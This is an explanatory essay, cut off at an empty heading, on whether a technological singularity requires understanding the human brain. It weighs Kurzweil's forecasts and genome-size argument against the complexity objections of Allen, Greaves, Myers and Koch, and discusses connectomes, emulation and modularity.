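# Can the human mind be understood well enough to bring about a technological singularity?

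## What the question asks and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people drive technological change faster than people can follow or predict. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership in 2005. Some critics argue that nobody could build such machines without first understanding or copying the human brain. They expect this to take far longer than forecasts of the singularity allow, or think it may be beyond science altogether. Others see no reason why a machine must resemble a brain or why its builders must understand one.

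The dispute is partly about facts, such as how much of a brain researchers can map, and partly about what "singularity" and "understanding" mean. Each word has several meanings, and some apparent disagreements about the brain are really disagreements about the meaning of one of these words.

### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

Stanislaw Ulam recalled that in the 1950s his colleague John von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer, described technological progress as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress at a faster pace.

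The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) proposed a mechanism that he called the intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. Its successor could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's argument starts once the first ultraintelligent machine exists. The human brain enters the debate through a separate question, which is how people would build that first machine.

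In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. He argued that once intelligences greater than ours drive progress, it will run much faster and will include the creation of still greater intelligences on a shorter time scale. He chose the term because he expected existing models of the world to stop working at that point. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from an intelligent computer, but large computer networks might also "wake up", people might join with their computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building an artificial one, because researchers could do it without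 "figuring out first what we really are".

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The online *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* points out that this is vaguer than the earlier usage. Kurzweil forecast the singularity for about 2045, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In his version, people merge with their machines and come to "fully understand human thinking". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, later explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly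 see, and not to any quantity becoming infinite.

Good described a feedback loop, Vinge described a breakdown of prediction caused by superhuman minds, and Kurzweil described a speed of change. A reader could accept one of these while rejecting another. Several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that a singularity had already begun, and whether they were right depends partly on whose definition applies.

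None of these accounts depends on whether machines have experiences. Vinge did write of computers that are "awake", but the runaway he described follows from what the machines can do. If a machine could design better machines than any engineer can, it would set off Good's loop whether or not it felt anything. The question here is therefore about how the brain processes information to turn input and memory into thought and action, not about whether experience accompanies that processing.

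### The exchange of October 2011

In October 2011, *MIT Technology Review* published "The Singularity Isn't Near" by Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft and later set up an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They supposed that a singularity might occur some day, but argued that it was a very long way off.

The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the core of their case. Kurzweil's law, they wrote, describes past rates of progress, and such laws can stop holding. They also argued that forecasts based on growing computer power overlook software. Faster hardware would only produce today's results sooner unless the software also became more capable, and in their view nobody can write the software a singularity needs without first understanding the foundations of human cognition scientifically. Vinge had conceded part of this in 1993,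 when he expected the software to take many false starts and therefore to arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

Where might the software come from? The research group AI Impacts, which studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed the argument in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, and found three possible routes in it:

- Researchers could work out in detail how the brain produces thought, and write software accordingly. Allen and Greaves held that this would take a massive acceleration of brain science. They saw no sign of one, and they expected each advance to make the next harder, an effect they named the complexity brake.
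- Researchers could duplicate a brain. Here the difficulty is that even a good scan shows only how the parts are arranged. A working model also requires knowledge of how the parts behave, and science had little of it.
- Engineers could build something equivalent to a brain from scratch. AI research in 2011 looked far from doing so, and Allen and Greaves thought that the complexity brake would slow this work too.

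The argument has to show that none of these routes will succeed before 2045, because one fast route is enough for the forecast to hold. Its weakest part is the treatment of building from scratch. Allen and Greaves wrote, in a passage quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, that people cannot create the software that could spark a singularity without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. That is hard to reconcile with a route that doesn't depend on understanding the brain, unless engineers who build from scratch also need a theory of cognition before they begin. AI Impacts judged that the article gave too little support for its claims about the pace of either brain science or AI, and that both remained open. To show that researchers will miss a particular date, one would need to measure the rate of progress and the distance left, beyond saying that progress is slow and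 the distance long.

Kurzweil answered within days. In *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), he complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was playing on, since the article cited only an essay from 2001. In the longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he defended his law by comparing it with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict where one particle of a gas will go, yet the properties of the gas as a whole are highly predictable. He held that single technology projects are similarly unpredictable, while the overall trend is predictable. The comparison makes the law look somewhat better founded than it is, because physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from the motions of its particles, but nobody has derived the growth of computing from the behavior of engineers.

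He also corrected Allen and Greaves's account of his plan. He wanted researchers to learn how individual types of brain cell work and how functional modules connect, and then use the resulting methods to guide the design of intelligent systems. He was not proposing, as they had suggested, to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding its functions.

On 13 October, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) had published a quite different reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He argued that the complexity of the brain was irrelevant because a singularity does not require understanding. Scanning technology, he wrote, lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

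### Requirement, possibility and timing

This exchange mixes three claims, and some could be true while others are false. The first is that a singularity requires an understanding of the mind, the second is that people could in principle reach that understanding, and the third is that they can reach it within decades.

Allen and Greaves agreed that a singularity requires understanding the human mind. They rejected the timetable but did not object in principle. Kurzweil was confident about both the possibility and the timetable, but he was more guarded than his critics about the requirement. He said that methods inspired by biology "can accelerate work in AI", and observed that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. Cannon rejected the requirement outright, and anyone who does so doesn't need to settle whether or when the mind can be understood.

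Some philosophers hold that people will never be able to explain the human mind, however long they try. If they are right, that would rule out a singularity only if a singularity required understanding the mind. Failing to understand the brain would not prevent people from building a machine that isn't based on it. Even a complete theory of human thought would not guarantee a singularity, because it might show how to build a machine as intelligent as a person but not how to build a more intelligent one. Vinge thought there was little doubt that the more intelligent machine would follow shortly after the first, but that is a separate step and needs its own argument.

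### What counts as understanding

Understanding a system can mean knowing its general principles, being able to predict its behavior, or having a full account of its mechanism, part by part. A person can have one of these without the others. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from long records and arithmetic, with no physical theory of how the Moon moves. An engineer who knows the principles of flight can design an aircraft without knowing what each muscle in a pigeon's wing does. Even a sound account of the mechanism may not make prediction possible. Physicists have had the equations for moving air since the nineteenth century, but detailed weather forecasts still fail after a couple of weeks because small errors in the starting measurements grow.

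Allen and Greaves wrote, in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, that a singularity on Kurzweil's timeline requires much faster progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain". Kurzweil's 2011 plan requires understanding only the working principles of a limited number of cell types and modules. Part of the disagreement about dates comes from this difference and would remain even if both sides agreed on how fast neuroscience is advancing. Kurzweil added to the confusion because he had promised in his book a full understanding of human thinking, which is more than his method needs.

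In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr sorted explanations more finely, by which of three questions they answer. One of his examples was a cash register. The first question is what problem the machine solves. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the order of the goods should not affect the bill, and buying an item and then returning it should leave the bill unchanged. The second question is what procedure the machine follows. It might represent prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column, carry the one and move left, or it might work in binary. The third question is what physical parts carry out the procedure, such as gears in an old register or transistors in a new one.

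These levels constrain one another only loosely. A mechanic could list every gear in the register without knowing that it adds, and an engineer who knows that shops need sums can build a register without opening another one. What science must understand about the brain likewise depends on the route taken. Engineers who build an intelligence from scratch need to understand the problem and find a procedure that works, whether or not the brain uses it. Kurzweil's program depends on understanding the brain's own procedures. Anyone who copies a brain starts from its parts and may hope that copying them will also reproduce its procedures.

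The analogy has an important limit, because Marr could state the cash register's problem in a line, while nobody has an equally short and exact statement of the problem that general intelligence solves.

### Neurons, connectomes and copies

These parts are mainly neurons, cells that carry signals as brief electrical pulses. A neuron passes its signals to other neurons at junctions called synapses, usually by releasing chemicals. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

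The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion, with something like 100 trillion connections between them. The fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse 500 times as many as the fly, and the human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. Forecasters who measure progress by how many times the number of neurons has multiplied, as Kurzweil does, will place a project that has reached the fly nearly a third of the way from worm to human, while those who measure it by the number of neurons will say the project has barely begun.

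To make a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, researchers chemically fix a dead brain and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometers thick. They image the sections with an electron microscope, software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), cautions that these images capture very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires.

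Researchers can use such data to build a simulation or an emulation, depending on what they want the model to match. Following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008, Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. A whole brain emulation does this for an entire brain.

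Their example is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, so it is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not turn the simulation into an emulation, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same text.

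The phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail" is an important part of the definition of an emulation, because nobody yet knows which level is enough. Neurons and synapses may suffice, or a faithful model may also have to include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or the states of individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. They also distinguish the kind of model from its quality, since a model can qualify as an emulation because of how it works and still predict the real brain badly.

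Kurzweil had in mind reverse engineering, which differs from emulation. It means studying a finished system to work out its principles of operation, so that engineers can use them in another one. A reverse engineer of the brain could discard most of what an emulation has to preserve, including everything that makes the brain one particular person's. But that engineer would have to discover why this arrangement of cells produces thought, which the builder of an emulation might never learn.

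## The case that the brain can be reverse-engineered within decades

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) made the fullest case that researchers will work out the brain's principles of operation in time for a singularity in the 2040s. He defended it in 2010 against the biologist PZ Myers and in 2011 against Allen. He applied his law of accelerating returns to brain scanning and brain modeling, which he counted as information technologies. He also argued that the brain's design is repetitive and compact, and that engineers need only its principles. The case therefore depends on both how fast knowledge of the brain is growing and how much of that knowledge engineers need.

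### Accelerating returns

Under the simplest form of the law of accelerating returns, each year's improvement is proportional to existing capability. Capability therefore doubles every d years and grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. If it doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Kurzweil often met colleagues who thought a detailed understanding of the brain's methods was a century or more away. He attributed this to a habit of projecting progress in a straight line.

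His best example is the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take fifteen years and finished two and a half years early. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post on the dispute with Myers, accepts the example but calls it a favorable one, because the last tenth of the genome was no harder to decode than the first. Where a problem gets harder as researchers advance, the added difficulty can cancel the gains from better tools. The example is less favorable than the post suggests, since the project left about 8 percent of the genome unread, and researchers finished the repetitive remainder only in 2022. The post's counterexample, speech recognition, has also become less convincing. Its accuracy seemed to have stalled in 2010, but within a few years neural networks trained on large amounts of recorded speech cut the error rate sharply.

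Kurzweil argued that brain research was also advancing exponentially. In 2005 he wrote that the overall resolution of scanning tools in space and time was doubling every year, and that databases of brain scans and models were doubling in size about as often. He predicted that in the 2020s billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, would observe a whole living brain from the inside. Researchers would then have the data and computing power to model all of it.

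Kurzweil cited the work of Lloyd Watts as evidence that researchers can get from data to a working model. Watts used studies of particular types of neuron and their connections to write software that mimics a large part of the human auditory system. The program has five parallel pathways and can locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil also expected reverse-engineering to get easier at larger scales, because a group of parts often has a simpler description than a single part. For example, describing the physics of one transistor takes difficult equations, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. He estimated that a functional equivalent of the brain needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a thousandth of what it would take to simulate the finer behavior of every synapse.

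A multiplying circuit is easy to describe because its designers arranged the transistors so that their physics could be ignored. The brain had no designer to separate its function from its physics in this way, so researchers have to find out region by region whether the two are separate. They have tended to start with the easier regions. The primary visual cortex contains a literal grid of neurons that corresponds to the field of vision, as *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* notes, but nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a word, with its spelling, sound and meaning.

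The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing collecting biological data with gaining biological insight. The data may grow exponentially while insight grows linearly. Kurzweil himself estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles about every year. Between 2005 and 2029, that would make developers 16 times more productive and improve the price-performance of processors 17-million-fold. If working out how a brain region computes is more like writing software than making chips, progress will still be exponential, but Kurzweil's dates will be much too early.

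He answers that engineers need far less insight than a neuroscientist might want. In the reply to Myers he compared the plan with aviation, which he saw as growing from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a moving fluid to its pressure. The comparison supports his view that engineers can do a great deal with a principle, but it is weaker support for his timetable, since Daniel Bernoulli published the principle in 1738 and the Wright brothers first flew in 1903.

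### The genome calculation

If the brain were too complicated to understand, faster research would not help much. Kurzweil's main argument that it can be understood is based on the size of the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder. Each can take one of four forms and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million.

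He then estimates the compressed size of the genome, much of which is repetitive. One sequence, called ALU, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Citing a 2001 study that reported a 90 percent reduction, he arrives at 80 million bytes. He supposes that a clever programmer could further shrink the parts that do not code for proteins, and settles on a range of 30 to 100 million bytes.

As a check, he makes a second estimate from the genes alone. About 26,000 genes, with some 3,000 useful bases each, come to 78 million bases, or 20 million bytes. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter words for only 21 meanings, and removing this redundancy leaves 15 million bytes. Further compression reduces this to below 12 million bytes, which he doubles to allow for the DNA that controls when genes are active. The result is 24 million bytes, which is below his range.

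By a 2010 talk, he had settled on 50 million bytes. According to Gizmodo, he assigned half of this to the brain and described those 25 million bytes as about a million lines of code, which works out at 25 bytes a line.

The compression step looks wrong. Without a second human genome as a reference, programs written specially for DNA shrink a human genome by only about a fifth, to some 600 million bytes. But comparisons between species offer another way to reach a figure like Kurzweil's. They suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of human DNA, and that most of the rest can change without harm. A tenth of 750 million bytes is 75 million, which is within his range. Halving the total to estimate the brain's share is little more than a guess, because many of the genes that build the brain also work in other organs, but a factor of two makes no difference to the argument.

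The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying the target neuron of one connection takes about 36 bits, so a full list of the wiring would fill about 450 trillion bytes, 600,000 times the capacity of the uncompressed genome. The genome cannot contain such a list, so it must contain rules that cells apply repeatedly. Kurzweil used this point against Allen in 2011, arguing that the brain cannot have a separate inherited design for every circuit.

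### Myers's objection

Myers read a report of the 2010 talk and called the talk's premise false. In a post that Gizmodo carried, he wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and a kind of conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, but does not encode the brain's design. He wrote that the brain takes shape as cells interact, and that biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

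Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed deriving a brain from its genome and that researchers would have to study the brain itself. He meant the calculation only to show that the brain, before it interacts with its environment, cannot contain more information than the genome supplies.

Myers rejected this as well in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, arguing that when a process starts from a seed of information and later interactions keep adding more, the size of the seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of the result. Similarly, the number of transistors in an Intel processor does not show how much information operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word require. A programmer who wrote a perfect emulator of the processor would still need the code for the game *Halo: Reach*.

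Kurzweil and Myers also disagreed about how much the brain repeats itself. Kurzweil had said that the cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers agreed that the cortex has broad arrays of similar elements, but wrote that each of its pyramidal neurons is also unique and that a brain built from identical copies would not work. This is a fair objection to describing one module and simply copying it. It does not affect the genome calculation, because Myers said that the genome does not specify these differences.

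*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* sides mostly with Myers and doubts that it makes sense to speak of a brain before it interacts with its environment. The brain is never the product of its inherited design alone. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, seeing in depth requires experience with both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language.

### What the bound limits

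Kurzweil and Myers used "complexity" in different senses. In information theory, the complexity of an object can mean the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct it. By this measure, a process that follows fixed rules adds almost no complexity. The Mandelbrot set, a shape with endless detail, is hardly more complex than the one-line formula that generates it. If an embryo built its brain from the genome by fixed rules, with no other input, the brain could be no more complex than the genome and the rules together. Myers's processor is not a counterexample, because its software comes from programmers and not from the chip.

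But brains also take in a great deal of information from outside, and chance adds more as they grow. The bound therefore covers only what a person inherits, and it assumes a living cell to read the genome and a normal environment to develop in. In an embryo, proteins fold and cells push against one another on their own, but an engineer who tried to run the genome as a program would have to simulate these processes.

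The bound also does not limit what an adult has learned. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain holds about a billion billion bits of information, roughly a billion times what he found in the genome. He also said in the 2010 talk that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it. This concession does little to weaken his argument, because an engineer who knew how brains learn would not need to know what any particular brain had learned.

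A more serious difficulty is that a short description can be very hard to find. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and nobody can find one by trying the possibilities. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes allow for 2^200,000,000 different programs, a number with about 60 million digits. Evolution found a working one by testing variations in living bodies over hundreds of millions of years. Researchers have the advantage of a finished brain to examine. The calculation is a good answer to anyone who says that the brain's inherited design is too large for people ever to handle, but it doesn't indicate how long the examination will take, so it gives no reason to expect success in 2030 rather than 2130.

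Later work on what the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck supports part of Kurzweil's picture. The roundworm's genome could easily list all of the animal's few thousand connections, but a mammal's genome could not, so a mammal's inborn abilities have to be inherited as compact rules. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tried this with artificial neural networks, replacing the full table of connection strengths with a much smaller network that generates them. They compressed some standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the resulting networks could perform close to the level of fully trained ones before any training. Compact rules can evidently specify a capable circuit. But Shuvaev and colleagues found their rules by training on the tasks, whereas a reverse engineer would have to infer them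 from a finished brain.

### S-curves and the knee

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth tends to follow an S-curve, which begins like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. The simplest S-curve grows at the rate rN(1 − N/K), where N is the quantity, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. When N has reached 1 percent of the ceiling, it is growing only 1 percent more slowly than an exponential would. Few real measurements are precise enough to show that difference, so a forecaster with only early data cannot tell which curve the growth is following.

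Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that understanding of the brain was approaching the "knee of the curve", where slow growth becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because it grows by the same factor in every equal interval, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Modis estimated that if the curve is an S-curve, a quantity at the apparent knee can grow only about another hundredfold.

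By 2006 Kurzweil agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, and said the turning point lies in its effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network's doubling from 10 million nodes to 20 million had far greater consequences.

He also accepts that particular technologies follow S-curves. Computing has passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and each time one approached its limit, engineers turned to the next. He thinks the overall trend can continue until it reaches physical limits, and that those are remote because computing one bit takes so little matter and energy.

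This is a reasonable answer for computers, although they have improved more slowly than he forecast. He expected that by around 2020 a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he thought was enough for the functional equivalent of a brain. Graphics cards at about that price performed roughly a hundredth as many at that time.

For brain science the answer is much weaker, because there is no physical argument that a new method must appear when an old one reaches its limits, and nobody has a unit for measuring progress. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much researchers know, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning it. He remarked that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but it will not be a million dollars in twenty years. At 5 percent interest that would take about 380 years, and to do it in twenty the money would have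 to double every nine months. Allen and Greaves went further and argued that the rate of learning falls as understanding deepens.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether human intelligence lies just above or just below the level needed to understand itself. Kurzweil replied that people can put models inside models, as when a model of a cell includes a model of its ribosomes, and that computers can handle models too complicated for anyone to picture. He granted that Hofstadter's worry would be justified if people had to rely on their unaided minds.

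### The dates

Kurzweil has changed his estimate of when the brain will be understood. In his 2005 book, he expected researchers to have the data and tools to simulate the entire brain in the 2020s. In 2006, he expected them to reverse-engineer the principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years, or by about 2026. In 2010, after the press reported that he had promised success by 2020, he said he had meant two decades, or about 2030.

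By December 2026 neuroscientists were nowhere near knowing the principles of several hundred brain regions, and they had no agreed account of how the cortex produces language or makes plans. Kurzweil may still claim success in 2030, because he promised only the "basic" principles. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* observes that this promise is vague enough for someone to claim success at any point, including 2010.

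His forecasts about instruments are easier to check. If resolution had doubled every year from 2005, it would have improved about two-million-fold by 2026. No method of imaging a living human brain has come close to that, and no one has scanned a brain with nanobots.

The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has fared much better. Kurzweil's criterion is the Turing test, in which judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with a human and with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's own test is harder. Under his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. Still, the 2029 date no longer seems fanciful, as it did to many people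 in 2005.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a functional simulation of human intelligence would pass the Turing test, and that its success would confirm that researchers had understood how the brain operates. Language models took a different route from the one he had stressed. They learn from text, and their engineers had no theory of the brain to work from, so a pass by one of them would not confirm that understanding. But Kurzweil also allowed for other sources of intelligent algorithms. In 2006 he offered reverse engineering as something like an existence proof, a reason to think that engineers would have the software within a couple of decades, whatever else they found in the meantime. On that reading, his forecast for AI could be right even if his forecast for neuroscience is wrong.

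In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In interviews that year, he acknowledged that the best people might still outperform machines at some skills, such as writing screenplays, for a few years after 2029. He now expected that in the 2030s the nanobots would connect the human cortex to computers outside the body. The singularity he predicts is a merger of people and machines, so it requires some device of this kind even if human-level AI is developed without a theory of the brain.

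## The case that understanding gets harder as it advances

Allen and Greaves think a theory of the human mind will come far too late for a singularity in 2045. Their main reason is the complexity brake, the claim that each advance makes the next one harder.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves began by arguing that, in research generally, scientists who go deeper into a natural system typically need more specialized knowledge to describe it and have to extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks the same is true of research on cancer and whole economies, where researchers make good progress until the growing complexity slows them down.

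Allen and Greaves thought the brain would be an extreme case because of how it came about. In a passage that Kling reprints, they compared it with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. Anyone who understands one memory cell understands them all. In the brain, they argued, evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually, so what researchers learn about one may not apply to the next. Researchers also find more variation between neurons as they look more closely.

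They also deny that discovery follows a predictable curve. In the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe slow laboratory work with "unpredictable flashes of insight", and new theories that force scientists to reconsider ideas they thought were settled. AI Impacts lists examples from neuroscience, including the discoveries that cortical neurons form columns and that heavy use can strengthen synapses lastingly, which is called long-term potentiation.

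They think better maps of the brain would not remove the difficulty. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their example of a bird. To simulate how a bird flies in various conditions, a programmer needs more than a complete diagram of its anatomy, because the diagram doesn't show how the parts work together. This is true of simulating an actual bird, but not of building an aircraft.

Allen and Greaves argued that the brake slows progress, but they did not think it would last forever. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws, so the increase in complexity should end one day. But they predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

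The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, made a similar argument by comparing transport with astronomy. While engineers went from propeller planes to rockets that have left the solar system, astronomers discovered billions of other galaxies, so the edge of the known universe receded faster than the rockets advanced. Loeb thinks discoveries in neuroscience are outpacing AI in the same way, since neuroscientists now know that a single neuron handles information in far more complex ways than a transistor does. But discovering other galaxies did not make Mars any farther away, and new detail about neurons delays an engineer only if intelligence depends on that detail. Loeb expects that much of it will matter, though he also says nobody can know in advance.

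### Koch's ten million years

Allen and Greaves did not quantify the complexity brake. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of Allen's brain institute, gave some numbers the following year in *Modular Biological Complexity* (Koch, 2012), published in *Science*. He was responding to predictions that computers would be able to simulate the whole human brain within a decade and that people would then understand how it works. Koch objected that a living system has large numbers of very different components, which interact over distances from nanometers to meters and over times from microseconds to years. Biologists cannot treat genes, proteins or cells as interchangeable, the way physicists can treat the molecules of an ideal gas. Koch wrote that to understand a living system completely, researchers must probe a large fraction of these interactions.

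He used Bell numbers to count the possible interactions, according to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. The Bell number of n objects is the number of ways to divide them into groups. Three neurons can be grouped in five ways: all separate, all together, or as any of three pairs with the third neuron left out. Ten neurons have 115,975 possible groupings. For the thousand or so proteins on the sending side of a typical synapse, the number of groupings has more than 1,900 digits.

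For 2 million neurons, roughly the number Koch used for a visual cortex, it has about 9.6 million digits. Even assuming that technology keeps getting faster, Koch estimated the time needed at about 10 million years.

If researchers checked one grouping in the first year and then ten times as many each year as the year before, they would need about one year for every digit in the total number of groupings, or some 9.6 million years. Starting at a trillion groupings a year would save only 12 years. Computers have improved much more slowly than tenfold a year. If their speed doubled every two years, the task would take about 64 million years.

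A smaller example shows why exponential gains in speed help so little. The protein p53, which suppresses tumors, has 27 sites that can each carry a phosphate group or not. Each site doubles the number of possible states, so p53 could theoretically have 2²⁷, or 134,217,728, as *Rule-based spatial modeling with diffusing, geometrically constrained molecules* calculates. Suppose a laboratory can examine about a thousand states this year, enough for a protein with ten sites, and doubles its speed every year. The number of sites it can handle grows by only one a year, so it would take 17 years to reach p53 and almost a thousand years to reach a protein with a thousand sites.

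Bell numbers grow even faster. Adding one neuron to 2 million multiplies the number of possible groupings by about 166,000. Even if computers became ten times faster every year, they would need about five years to make up for that one neuron.

But a Bell number counts all the ways in which neurons could form groups, and a brain has only one of these arrangements at any moment. Finding it doesn't require checking them all. Ten dinner guests could divide themselves among tables in 115,975 ways, but asking of each pair whether they sat together would reveal the actual arrangement in at most 45 questions. The 2 million neurons form about 2 trillion pairs. A laboratory that tested a million pairs in its first year and doubled its speed annually would finish in 21 years. Most of those pairs also have no direct connection. At the human average of roughly 1,200 connections per neuron, 2 million neurons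 would have only about 2 billion connections.

Koch could answer that testing pairs does not reveal everything. Suppose a neuron fires only when exactly one of its two inputs is active, and each input is active half the time, independently of the other. An experimenter who records the neuron with either input alone will find no relation between them, because the connection shows up only when all three are recorded together. If the brain relies heavily on such effects, researchers will have to test many larger combinations as well.

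*Group structure as a foundation for entropies* (2025) repeats a conjecture that the brain's available states grow faster than exponentially with the number of regions involved. The paper explains that interactions between parts can create new states, as when two hydrogen atoms form a molecule, or rule states out, so that their number grows more slowly than exponentially. In principle, researchers could test the conjecture by comparing a piece of brain tissue with one twice its size.

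### Modules as a way out

Koch did not conclude that the task was hopeless. He pointed to electronic circuits, in which engineers group components into modules. Someone who knows what each module does can work out how it affects the others while ignoring its insides.

Grouping parts into modules reduces the work even when only pairs are counted. Two million parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 2 trillion. Ten modules of 200,000 parts would each contain about 20 billion pairs, for a total of about 200 billion. Adding the 45 pairs of modules still leaves about a tenth of the original number. A thousand modules of 2,000 parts would leave about 2 billion pairs within modules and half a million pairs of modules.

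With Bell numbers, dividing the neurons into ten modules would not shorten the work enough. A single module of 200,000 neurons would still take about 780,000 years, at the pace that gave almost 10 million years for all the neurons together. But if the neurons form groups of ten, these groups form larger groups of ten, and so on, there are about 222,000 groups at all levels. Each has at most 115,975 possible groupings of its members, or about 26 billion in total. At the same pace, researchers would check them all in about eleven years. The calculation can therefore give almost any answer, depending on how modular the brain is.

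All these savings require that a part in one module affects other modules only through what its own module does as a whole. Biologists have a general reason to expect something like this. The economist Herbert Simon thought that complex systems evolve much faster when they have stable intermediate forms. He illustrated this with a story about two watchmakers, which Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) retell in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever a customer interrupts him. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work when he is interrupted.

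Cells do seem to work this way. A mammalian cell has about 20,000 active genes, but their proteins rarely act alone. *Sequences and consequences* supposes that they work in assemblies of ten on average, which leaves about 2,000 devices to understand. It estimates that the cell's division into compartments reduces the complexity by another factor of ten.

The boundaries between modules are less clear than in a watch, though. The sending side of a synapse, which Koch used as an example, releases chemical signals in several steps. *Molecular Machines in the Synapse* reports that individual proteins there contribute to more than one step, so researchers cannot assign each protein to a single module and ignore it when studying the others.

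Some evidence also points to modules among neurons. In a study reported by Medical Xpress (2016), Wei-Chung Allen Lee, Vincent Bonin and colleagues recorded which neurons in a mouse's visual cortex responded to bars at particular angles, then cut the same tissue into ultrathin slices, imaged it and traced the connections. Lee described the result as some of the first anatomical evidence for modular architecture in a cortical network. A further concern, from the Scientific American blog post, is that the brain's modules may change from one moment to the next. Psychologists who ask whether the mind is modular have also often argued at cross-purposes, because they use the word in significantly different ways, as Colombo (2013) observes in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*.

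### How repetitive the brain is

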